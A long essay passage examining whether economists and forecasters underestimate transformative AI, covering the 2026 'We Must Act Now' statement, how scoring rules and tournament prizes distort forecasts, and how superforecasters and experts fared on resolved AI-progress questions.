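Economists have also openly contradicted Acemoglu. Aghion and Bunel gave a much higher estimate, and the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson told *Fortune* that many of Acemoglu's projections puzzled him, as Lichtenberg (2026) recalled in *We are driving in the fog*. Neither Aghion nor Brynjolfsson had much to fear, so their example may not reassure a doctoral student. But the person who made the original claim was from outside the profession and gave no example of an economist who had suffered for disagreeing with Acemoglu.

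### Other reasons for not writing about it

Many economists may simply doubt that transformative AI is coming soon. In another online debate, a defender of the profession argued that economists, like most academics, don't expect superintelligence within about a decade, and that a healthy suspicion of grandiose claims makes them right more often than not. A critic replied that timing can't be the whole explanation, because people worry about the climate in 2050 or even 2100, and anyone who really expected superintelligence within 50 years would find it hard to ignore.

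Some economists blame their training for the profession's reluctance to take transformative AI seriously. For two centuries, economists have told an anxious public that machines raise living standards and create new jobs, and they have mostly been right. An economist who learned this lesson well may apply it to AI sincerely, but out of habit.

Others say that economics has little to offer on the subject. They argue that if AI kills everyone, nothing is scarce and economists have nothing to study; if AI is an ordinary technology, economists can use existing models; and if it makes intelligent labour almost free, they have no data on such a world and can only speculate. The claim that they can only speculate is too strong, since Growiec and Prettner's paper and Charles Jones's both analyse the risk of extinction without data from the future.

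Economists who take transformative AI seriously can also leave academia. According to The Economist's *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* (2026), most academic economists seem "oddly uninterested" in AI's impact, and the centre of AI economics is moving away from universities. Cunningham and Becker both fit this pattern. Such departures make university departments look more sceptical through a selection effect.

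Some respectable institutions have discussed extreme outcomes in public. In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, a regional arm of the US central bank, published a chart of living standards that included two versions of a singularity, the point at which AI begins to escape human control. Living standards soar in one version, and humanity dies out in the other. A third line shows an economy that grows only slightly faster than before. Including a scenario in a chart is a much weaker commitment than assigning it a probability, but researchers who feared ridicule for mentioning extinction would have left it out.

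### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, economists issued a much more prominent statement, organised by Brynjolfsson, Cunningham, Ajay Agrawal and Anton Korinek and signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Two days later, it had nearly 2,000 signers (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026). The signers ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen and Niall Ferguson on the right. PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders and Economists Call for AI Guardrails to Protect Workers* counted ten people affiliated with Anthropic and six with OpenAI among them.

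In the 88-word statement, the signers warn that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". This could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They mention the risk of large-scale job losses and the opportunity for much higher living standards. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study transformative AI now and to create "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it toward complementing people.

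Signing the statement doesn't commit an economist to a probability or a particular policy. Someone who gives the transformation a 5% chance can sign in good conscience, and nothing that happens in the next ten years can prove her wrong. Cunningham's own argument includes a figure of more than 10%, but the statement he helped organise doesn't include one. Axios attributes the statement's broad support to the organisers' decision to keep it "tight and vague". Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI's Economic Reckoning* that the Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz signed even though he thought the statement was too weak.

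A month earlier, *The Wall Street Journal* had asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The July statement is compatible with any of these answers.

### Why Acemoglu signed

Acemoglu's signature drew particular attention because he had been the best-known sceptic. He told Guggenheim that the acceleration in AI around the end of 2025 had surprised him, and that AI agents had become much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks. He still thought it unrealistic that AI would do 40 or 50% of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, a claim he attributed to Dario Amodei. But he said AI could "definitely" do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years, which he called a lot.

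The change is real but limited. Acemoglu's 2024 estimate assumed that AI would affect about 4.6% of the economy's tasks. If he now means 10% in the same sense and keeps his other assumptions, the estimated productivity gain over ten years rises from 0.66% to about 1.4%, which is still far from transformative. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* that in August he was still frustrated with the debate about AI and thought that giving in to fear was the worst response.

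He also had a reason to sign that was unrelated to forecasting. *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* (Smith, 2026) quotes him as writing that he could not sign the first version and had helped to revise it. He cared most about the ending, which was about steering AI to complement workers, something he had advocated for over a decade. His signature is therefore better evidence of his views on policy than of his expectations about growth.

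Refusals to sign are just as hard to interpret. Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's longtime co-author, explained his refusal in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* (McAfee, 2026). He thought "may" was too weak in the text that Acemoglu accepted, and would have written that AI is likely to become radically more powerful, although he doubted that it would transform the economy by 2030. He refused because he opposed steering the technology before anyone knew its effects.

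### Courage, evidence or a cheap claim

The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see where AI is taking the economy* quotes Brynjolfsson as seeing "a notable change in the profession". He could have meant that economists had changed their minds or had become more willing to speak. The rapid growth from 200 signatures to almost 2,000 looks like a preference cascade, in which people reveal views they had kept private as others do the same, but an online statement with famous backers can attract signatures quickly without one. The organisers also recruited the first signers privately, so that none of them had to go first. This is a good way to overcome fear of ridicule, but it would work equally well on people who had recently changed their minds.

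To identify a cascade, researchers would need to know what the signers privately believed a few years earlier. Acemoglu, the signer whose change of view has received the most attention, says new evidence surprised him. His account is plausible because AI agents did improve a great deal in the months he mentions, and he had never seemed afraid to say what he thought.

Criticism of the statement suggests that economists no longer treat the idea of transformative AI as embarrassing. If they did, the idea would have been an easy target, but critics mostly didn't attack it. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution responded with "You must be kidding", but he accepted that AI might have big effects and objected to policymakers acting before they understood them. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, refused to sign to protect his reputation, but he was worried that people might later associate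 him with policies he hadn't seen, not that they would think he believed in powerful AI.

By July 2026, then, an eminent economist had little to lose by saying publicly that AI might outdo the Industrial Revolution, especially alongside 16 Nobel laureates. A young economist who puts the chance at 60% in her own paper takes a greater risk, and the statement is almost no evidence of how her colleagues would treat her.

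### Colleagues who say nothing

Growiec, Becker and Cunningham all want economists to pay more attention to transformative AI, so they have reasons to notice resistance and to attribute it to timidity. Growiec was openly frustrated by the rejection of his paper, and an author can't easily tell whether an editor disliked the subject or the manuscript. Becker was also recruiting for a field he considers desperately short of people.

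He doesn't name the professors who "privately agree" or say how many there are. Five professors would be 1% of the group if he had asked 500, but half if he had asked ten. His acquaintances are probably not typical, since an economist who finds the subject silly has little reason to discuss it with someone at METR.

Even in private, economists may adjust what they say about AI to suit their listeners. A professor who sounds less convinced in a faculty meeting may sound more convinced than she is over coffee with an AI researcher. Colleagues who never mention the subject are even harder to count, because they may fear ridicule, think explosive growth is impossible, or prefer to study something else, such as housing.

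## How scoring on short-horizon questions treats forecasts of radical change

Tournament forecasters have to give probabilities, unlike economists who avoid the subject of AI. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters no reason to report a probability other than the one they believe, however radical the event. But organisers rank people by their actual scores, and over a few dozen questions a forecaster who never expects much to change can score well by luck.

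### Two forecasters and ten questions

Suppose two people forecast whether each of ten radical events will happen within a year. Each event has a 10% chance. A sceptic gives every event 2%, and her rival gives every event 10%, which is correct. These are their Brier scores on a single question, where lower is better:

| | Event happens | Nothing happens | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic (2%) | 0.9604 | 0.0004 | 0.0964 |
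| Rival (10%) | 0.8100 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |

The rival expects the better score, as he should under a proper scoring rule. When an event happens, the sceptic falls behind her rival by almost 16 times as much as she gains on a question where nothing happens, so one event in ten questions puts him ahead. But if the events are independent, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of them happens and the sceptic gets the better score.

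If either all ten events happen or none do, then 90% of the time none happ​en and the sceptic wins. Questions about AI probably fall between this case and full independence. One advance in reasoning could settle questions about mathematics, programming and scientific research at once, so ten questions about AI may provide little more information than two or three independent ones.

If the questions are independent, asking more of them makes the sceptic less likely to outscore her rival, and after 100 questions her chance falls to about 6%. A different scoring rule wouldn't help her rival in a year when the events don't happen, because every proper rule would still give the better score to whoever assigned them the lower probability.

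Scoring can also influence which questions people answer. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.02 on a 2% event, 0.09 on a 10% event and 0.25 on a coin toss. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that a forecaster who wants to protect an average score of 0.09 should skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. Forecasters who can choose their questions therefore have a reason to avoid those on which radical change is a serious possibility. Organisers can reduce this problem by comparing people who answered the same questions. For example, Good Judgment Open's leaderboards rank forecasters against others in the same set of questions, according to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

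### Who becomes a superforecaster

Most superforecasters earned the title in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that they finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one of the tournament's years. Others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and the company that runs it added them to its list. In 2021, this second route required ranking in the top 2% and making more than 100 forecasts.

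The research that made superforecasters famous used questions about topics such as Spanish bond yields during the Greek debt crisis and casualties from naval confrontations in the South and East China Seas. The status quo usually survives for a few months on questions like these, so selecting the top scorers could favour people who habitually expect little change. Suppose 1,000 people enter a tournament, half of them sceptics who give every event a low probability and half people who give every event a higher one. If none of the events happens, the top 20 will all be sceptics, even though everyone reported honestly.

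In a real tournament, forecasters also differ in how well they predict elections and prices, and these differences probably affect their rankings more than a habit of expecting no change. In a quiet year, the sceptic gains just under 0.01 per question on her rival. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more, so the habit would mostly affect the order of forecasters whose scores were already close.

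Superforecasters have also kept up their performance over several years of geopolitical questions, and *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes them as surprisingly well calibrated on a broad range of subjects. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Someone who gave those events a 2% chance would prove poorly calibrated after enough questions. Selecting forecasters by their scores has therefore probably not produced a group that understates geopolitical change. It is less clear whether a good sense of how often governments fall or prices jump carries over to forecasting a technology that improves quickly.

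The team that won the IARPA tournament also "extremized" its combined forecasts, pushing them toward 0% or 100%, so that 30% might become 15%. This makes sense when forecasters start near 50% and each has part of the evidence, but it could understate the chance of radical change when they start from a low prior. Suppose everyone starts at 5%, and two people have independent evidence that raises each one's estimate to 14%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would say 32%, but extremizing would push the combined forecast below 14%. Extremizing doesn't affect Murphy and colleagues' figures, which are mostly plain medians.

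### A rock that predicts no change

Scott Alexander made the best-known version of this argument in "Heuristics That Almost Always Work", a 2022 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In it, a guard works at a shop that nobody wants to rob. Every noise he hears turns out to be the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but the shop could replace him with a rock that had "there are no robbers" written on it. Alexander makes the same point about a futurist who dismisses every prediction of upheaval and ends up with the best Brier score of anyone.

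The essay is a useful warning about any consensus whose members all rely on the same habit. But Alexander invented his cases to show that such experts could exist, so they are not evidence that superforecasters or economists behave this way. An expert who studies the evidence and concludes that nothing unusual is happening gives the same answer as one who says so out of habit.

How well a futurist scores by always predicting no change also depends on his competitors. If they are easily taken in by hype, he will beat them. If they know the base rates as well as he does, he gains very little. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and he gives it 0%. When the event doesn't happen, his Brier score is better than the crowd's by only 0.0025, a much smaller margin than good forecasters usually achieve. He would therefore struggle to reach the top 2% of a tournament against sensible competitors.

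The guard's mistake matters mainly because of the stakes. If the true chance of robbers is 0.1% and he says zero, his expected Brier score is worse by only one millionth. When all questions are weighted equally, his error barely affects his overall score, even if a robbery would ruin the shop. Likewise, someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 1% will get almost identical scores for as long as no catastrophe happens.

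### Prizes and platforms that reward bold forecasts

Many tournaments give prizes only to the top few forecasters, which gives the others a reason to gamble. In 2007, Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler proved this for two competing forecasters. Sempere and Lawsen estimated the size of the incentive by simulating a tournament with five questions, 30 ordinary players and one forecaster who knew the true probability distribution behind every question. When she reported those distributions honestly, she reached the top three only 13.5% of the time. Distorting her forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With about ten questions, she had much less to gain by distorting one.

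They also simulated ten yes-or-no questions. Skilled forecasters who took their answer closest to 50% and randomly changed it to 0% or 100% reached the top five most often. Skilled forecasters who reported honestly reached it least often, behind even unskilled forecasters, some of whom got lucky.

Such contests favour exaggeration in both directions, but most of it can be downward when the events are unlikely. Suppose 31 people compete for one prize on the ten linked questions, and all believe the events have a 10% chance. If everyone says 10%, one person who switches to 0% wins 90% of the time. Once most people are at 0%, saying 100% becomes attractive, because few others will share the prize if the events happen. The contest settles with 28 people at 0% and three at 100%. The average forecast is still about 10%, but the median is zero, and a researcher who published only the median would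 conclude that forecasters had ruled out radical change. Real forecasters are unlikely to exaggerate this much.

Good Judgment Open, meanwhile, had a rule that rewarded people for overstating sudden change. Its score, as it stood in 2021, averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open. If an event happened early, the question closed early, and the first few days counted as the whole question. Sempere and Lawsen consider an event with a 10% chance of happening in two weeks. If it doesn't happen, the question stays open for a year and resolves as no. A forecaster who says p for the first two weeks and zero afterwards expects a score of

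0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

The second term is small because two weeks is a small fraction of a year. Her best report is therefore p = 74%, even though she believes the probability is 10%.

Sempere and Lawsen thought they saw this pattern in forecasts of whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. The crowd's early probabilities seemed much too high to them, though they doubted that forecasters had inflated them on purpose. Good Judgment told them that it already knew about the flaw and had raised it during the IARPA tournament, where other participants voted against fixing it. The private platform for superforecasters uses a proper scoring rule, but some superforecasters are recruited from the public site, so they may owe their places partly to overstating the chance of sudden change. This counts against the idea that selection favours people who expect no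 sudden change.

Questions that take years to resolve can have a similar effect. A forecaster in the top 1% on a platform run by a Georgetown University research centre discussed a question about whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook under antitrust law. He noted that a yes would earn him many points, while a no could come only years later, when he probably wouldn't care about his score. A forecaster who thinks this way will put the probability of change too high, and many questions about AI have the same structure.

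Other rules encourage herding. On Metaculus, another public forecasting site, people earned points on each question and usually lost them only if they were both wrong and confident. One of the two researchers, who was among the site's top 50 forecasters, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months just by copying the community's median forecast. When many people do this, the crowd responds more slowly to news. Competition also discourages people from sharing what they know. One leading Metaculus forecaster said he had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. A tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize eventually required each participant to publish at least three comments.

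### Scoring a forecast before anyone knows the truth

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, consider ordinary tournaments a poor fit for questions about risks such as human extinction, because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly. They favour reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn more the better they predict other skilled forecasters' answers. Organisers can then pay them within days. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* that if all the forecasters expect one another to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on.

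Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could later be checked. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. They offered one group prizes for accuracy. A second group competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of superforecasters, and a third could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were almost equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a measure that included each person's whole range of estimates, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

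This is encouraging, but it doesn't settle what happens on questions about AI in 2050. People can easily look up the recent temperature in Sydney or the price of oil, and superforecasters had a proven track record on short-term questions. Both the data and the track record are worse for long-run questions about AI.

### When reciprocal scoring pulls forecasts toward the consensus

In Karger, Monrad and colleagues' model, a forecaster cares about the truth and about the prize. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, she chooses a forecast f to maximise

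−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)²

where θ is the true value, f̄ is the average of the other forecasts, α is the weight she puts on the truth, and π is the size of the prize. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects others to say. In the model these are the same, because forecasters share no prior. Her own signal is her best guess about the truth and also about everyone else's signals, so she reports it honestly.

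When forecasters share a prior, the honest forecast differs from the one a forecaster would report to win the prize. The economist in the earlier example has a prior of 2% growth, a signal of 10% and an honest forecast of 4%. She knows that the others also start from 2%. If growth is 4%, their signals will average 4% and their honest forecasts will average 2.5%. If she wants only the prize, she should therefore report 2.5%, the same figure she would publish to look well informed. If everyone wants only the prize, the forecasts collapse to 2%. If everyone puts equal weight on the truth and the prize, she reports about 3.1%.

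Reciprocal scoring thus pulls forecasts toward the consensus when people share a strong prior and someone has unusual evidence or interprets evidence unusually. An AI researcher who expects explosive growth and knows that the panel doesn't would be in this position. A sceptic would be in the same position if the panel expected AGI within three years.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues anticipated some of these problems. They argue that predicting bias in the other forecasters stops being a winning strategy when those forecasters are known to have excellent records. For private information, such as an article in a language that few people read, their remedy is large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%, so a forecaster who has found it should use it. They would deal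 with laziness and collusion by rewarding good written arguments and keeping team membership anonymous.

The reply about private information works well for facts, but less well for judgement. Someone who reads the same papers as everyone else and finds them more alarming isn't relying on a fact that the other team could also find. The reply about bias depends on whether a good record in geopolitics carries over to AI, which is one of the points in dispute. If the panel has a blind spot, a forecaster who notices it loses money by correcting for it.

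They also tried the method in August 2020 with two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters, who estimated how various policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. All seven had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was objectively inaccurate. Four had thought the other team might be biased.

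The teams agreed on the policies, but their forecasts of total deaths were far too low. Their combined median was 280,000 deaths for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. Actual deaths were just under 379,000 in 2020 and just under 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The typical forecaster had given only a 5% chance that deaths in 2021 would exceed 300,000. The scoring method may not be to blame, because other projections for 2020 were similar and no comparable group was scored under a different rule. Still, the two teams shared a large error even though they predicted each other well.

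Organisers can reduce the pressure to give conventional forecasts by asking participants separately for their own forecasts and for predictions of what others will say. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this for years after 2030, so participants could express an unusual view without losing points. The problem returns if readers give more weight to the participants who were best at predicting others. In that tournament, those participants tended to be less worried about catastrophe. Superforecasters predicted others better mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because they are a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

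### Questions that a future panel will settle

Murphy and colleagues' Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI, and offers prizes for accuracy. Outside data will settle most of its questions, but some depend on the panel's judgement. In one such question, from 2025, participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched what had happened.

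Murphy and colleagues at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. But they had asked for a share of panellists, not a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 10% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. The share she should expect is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

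Her best answer is 26% if organisers grade her by squared error, but 10% if they grade her by absolute error, because 10% is the most likely share. Another expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of her colleagues to disagree, would answer about 25%. That is close to the first expert's 26%, although the first expert thinks rapid progress is quite possible and the second has ruled it out.

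Readers pointed out the mistake on an online forum, and the team corrected the wording. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The corrected wording still doesn't show what the experts believed. At least one superforecaster said he had answered as though the question asked for his own probability, and nobody knows how many others did the same.

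The team asked experts to forecast the panel's verdict because that forecast can be graded even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. The pull toward consensus should also be weaker than in reciprocal scoring, because the panel will judge after seeing five more years of AI. But an expert who is sure that progress will be rapid should still give a low answer if she thinks her colleagues will be slow to admit it.

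In their 2026 survey on the economic effects of AI, Karger and colleagues again used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios but asked respondents for their own probability of each. This makes the answers much easier to interpret, but nobody can reward the respondents who were right without an agreed way to decide which scenario came true.

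## What forecasting tournaments show about errors on AI

Some tournament questions about AI have now resolved, so researchers can check whether skilled forecasters underestimated AI progress. The most informative set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

### The 2022 tournament

The tournament's 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, mostly on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. They first made their forecasts alone, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions online in separate groups. After that, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the two sides argued before everyone forecast again.

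Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, as Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The tournament he discusses therefore gave most of its prize money to people who persuaded other participants, guessed what others would forecast, or correctly predicted smaller events, such as a limited nuclear exchange.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI went on to achieve, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

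| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Participants made these forecasts in 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. AI has since advanced far beyond school-competition mathematics. In September 2026, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

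The four results had a common cause, since language models got much better at reasoning. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. If they are instead counted as a single event, the superforecasters gave it roughly a 10% chance, and events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance still happen one time in ten. The tournament is therefore decent evidence that the experts understood AI better than the superforecasters did, but weaker evidence that either group was biased.

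Superforecasters probably weren't hiding what they believed, because the organisers rewarded accuracy. The domain experts also gave these results low probabilities, though they had chosen to work on AI and so presumably had less to fear from looking excited about it. Incentives could still have had an effect earlier, if superforecasters were selected partly for their scores on questions where little changes.

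### Too much faith in climate technology

Superforecasters and experts both expected far too much progress in two climate technologies, which suggests that superforecasters didn't underestimate AI simply out of a habit of expecting no change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, but superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

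These errors are evidence against a general habit of expecting no change, but not against shifting forecasts toward the consensus, because the consensus on hydrogen in 2022 was optimistic. In 2021, for example, the US Department of Energy set a goal of cutting the price of clean hydrogen to $1 per kilogram within a decade. Forecasters could have been too optimistic about hydrogen and too pessimistic about AI because they stayed close to respectable opinion, or because they knew little about either technology and honestly relied on what specialists had published.

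On both climate technologies and all four AI results, superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did. They seem to have discounted the enthusiasm of people who work in a field, which brought them closer to the truth on climate technology and further from it on AI. This is reasonable for forecasters who can't tell in advance which field will meet its experts' expectations, and they could do it without fearing for their reputations.

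Across all 38 questions, the accuracy of the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters did worse on AI, so they presumably made up for it on other questions. Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants were no more accurate than a rule that always predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But if participants had been too conservative on most questions, their forecasts should have differed only slightly from the no-change rule's, and in the right direction. The simplest explanation is that many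 of the changes they predicted were mistaken.

Some of these mistakes were noise, with one person guessing too high and another too low. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts cancels much of that noise, and it improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend.

### Contests about AI alone

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, ran a forecasting contest on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and that the superforecasters, whom Steinhardt recruited through the forecasting company Hypermind, were furthest off. In the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated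 progress.

This repeated error is the best evidence from any of these contests that superforecasters were too conservative about AI. Fear of looking gullible doesn't explain it well, because after the first year's results, another low forecast was the obvious way to look foolish. A strong and sincere belief that progress is usually slow seems a more likely explanation. Scoring alone doesn't explain the error either, because the crowd on Metaculus, where people also compete for points, was among the best calibrated in the contest.

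In an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of relevant publications. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, although that error was small enough to be chance, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Fear of believing the hype should have led them to guess low on all of these. They may have had particular trouble with benchmarks because scores often stay low for years and then rise steeply. Overall, they scored much worse than Metaculus users normally do on questions of this type.

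The most useful recent comparison involves people whose bias, if they have one, should run the other way. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began asking its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025. Half of the 421 respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

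| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
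| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents overestimated how well AI would score on SWE-bench Verified. Some had reasoned that companies were working hard to raise their scores on this benchmark, and that scores climb quickly once they start to rise. Respondents also greatly overestimated public concern about technology. But they underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. They had started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that even if they had started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the growth rates many of them assumed would have produced at most about $19 billion.

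Readers of AI Digest had little reason to fear that their peers would mock them for a high revenue forecast, but they still guessed far too low. People can therefore underestimate AI even when they face no professional penalty for a bold forecast. One of the readers' errors involved the incentives of AI companies. Many respondents thought the companies would avoid publishing high scores on Cybench because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, but the companies published them.

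### What the expert panel got wrong in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has only a short record of results, and most of its questions concern 2030 or later. In late 2025, panellists forecast the best score AI would achieve on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the median forecast for 2030 about five years early. The institute says the question will resolve at that figure or higher.

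The miss is smaller than it sounds, because a score of 33% meant solving five of 15 problems. A reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's article that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem and together had solved three. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to those AI could already solve. Not everyone on the panel expected slow progress, since a quarter of the superforecasters had forecast a score of at least 60% by 2030.

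Panellists made a similar error in spring 2026, when they forecast the length of software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. METR, which runs this test, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The figure was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by December, and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Superforecasters were no more conservative than experts this time. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

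Superforecasters also changed their minds more than experts did. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale of technological importance, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average superforecaster went from 7.50 to 7.89 and the average expert from 7.86 to 8.06, which closed more than half of the gap in nine months. If years of scoring had left superforecasters unable to take radical change seriously, they should have moved less than the experts. Their larger shift also makes it less likely that they were just following a moving consensus.

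Another of the panel's questions shows how a forecaster can misjudge a technology and still get a good score. In 2025, experts and superforecasters both gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave 60% by 2040. About a year after these forecasts, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes. The forecasting question is still unresolved, because a solution counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, has recognised it. The institute waits at least two years after publication, and it took seven to recognise the only solution it has accepted so far.

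Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explained in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he had found this rule and put the chance for 2027 at 2%. He was pleased because it would "reflect well on my Brier score". He was right about the rule, and he should get an almost perfect score for 2027 even though OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems in 2026. Panellists who gave 20% for 2030 may also have doubted the Clay Institute's speed rather than the AI's ability. If recognition takes seven years again, the question will resolve as no for 2030, and the lowest forecasts will get the best scores.

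Mayland's forecast for 2030 was 40%, twice the panel's median. He also said he was more likely to be underestimating AI progress than overestimating it. A forecaster who believes that should raise his forecast until the two errors look equally likely. But Mayland said this before giving his figures, so he may already have adjusted them.

### Forecasting their own replacement

Superforecasters have a professional interest in when AI will forecast better than they do. The median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. The group with the most to lose expected the change soonest, which is hard to explain if they forecast in their own interest.

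Many of them added that an early AI win would not mean much. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* lists their reasons. For instance, the human score dates from a single round in 2024, and so many AI systems enter that one may eventually win by chance. Good Judgment has an interest in this argument too, because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the points are sound. Good Judgment also noted at the time that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI system on questions taken from prediction platforms.

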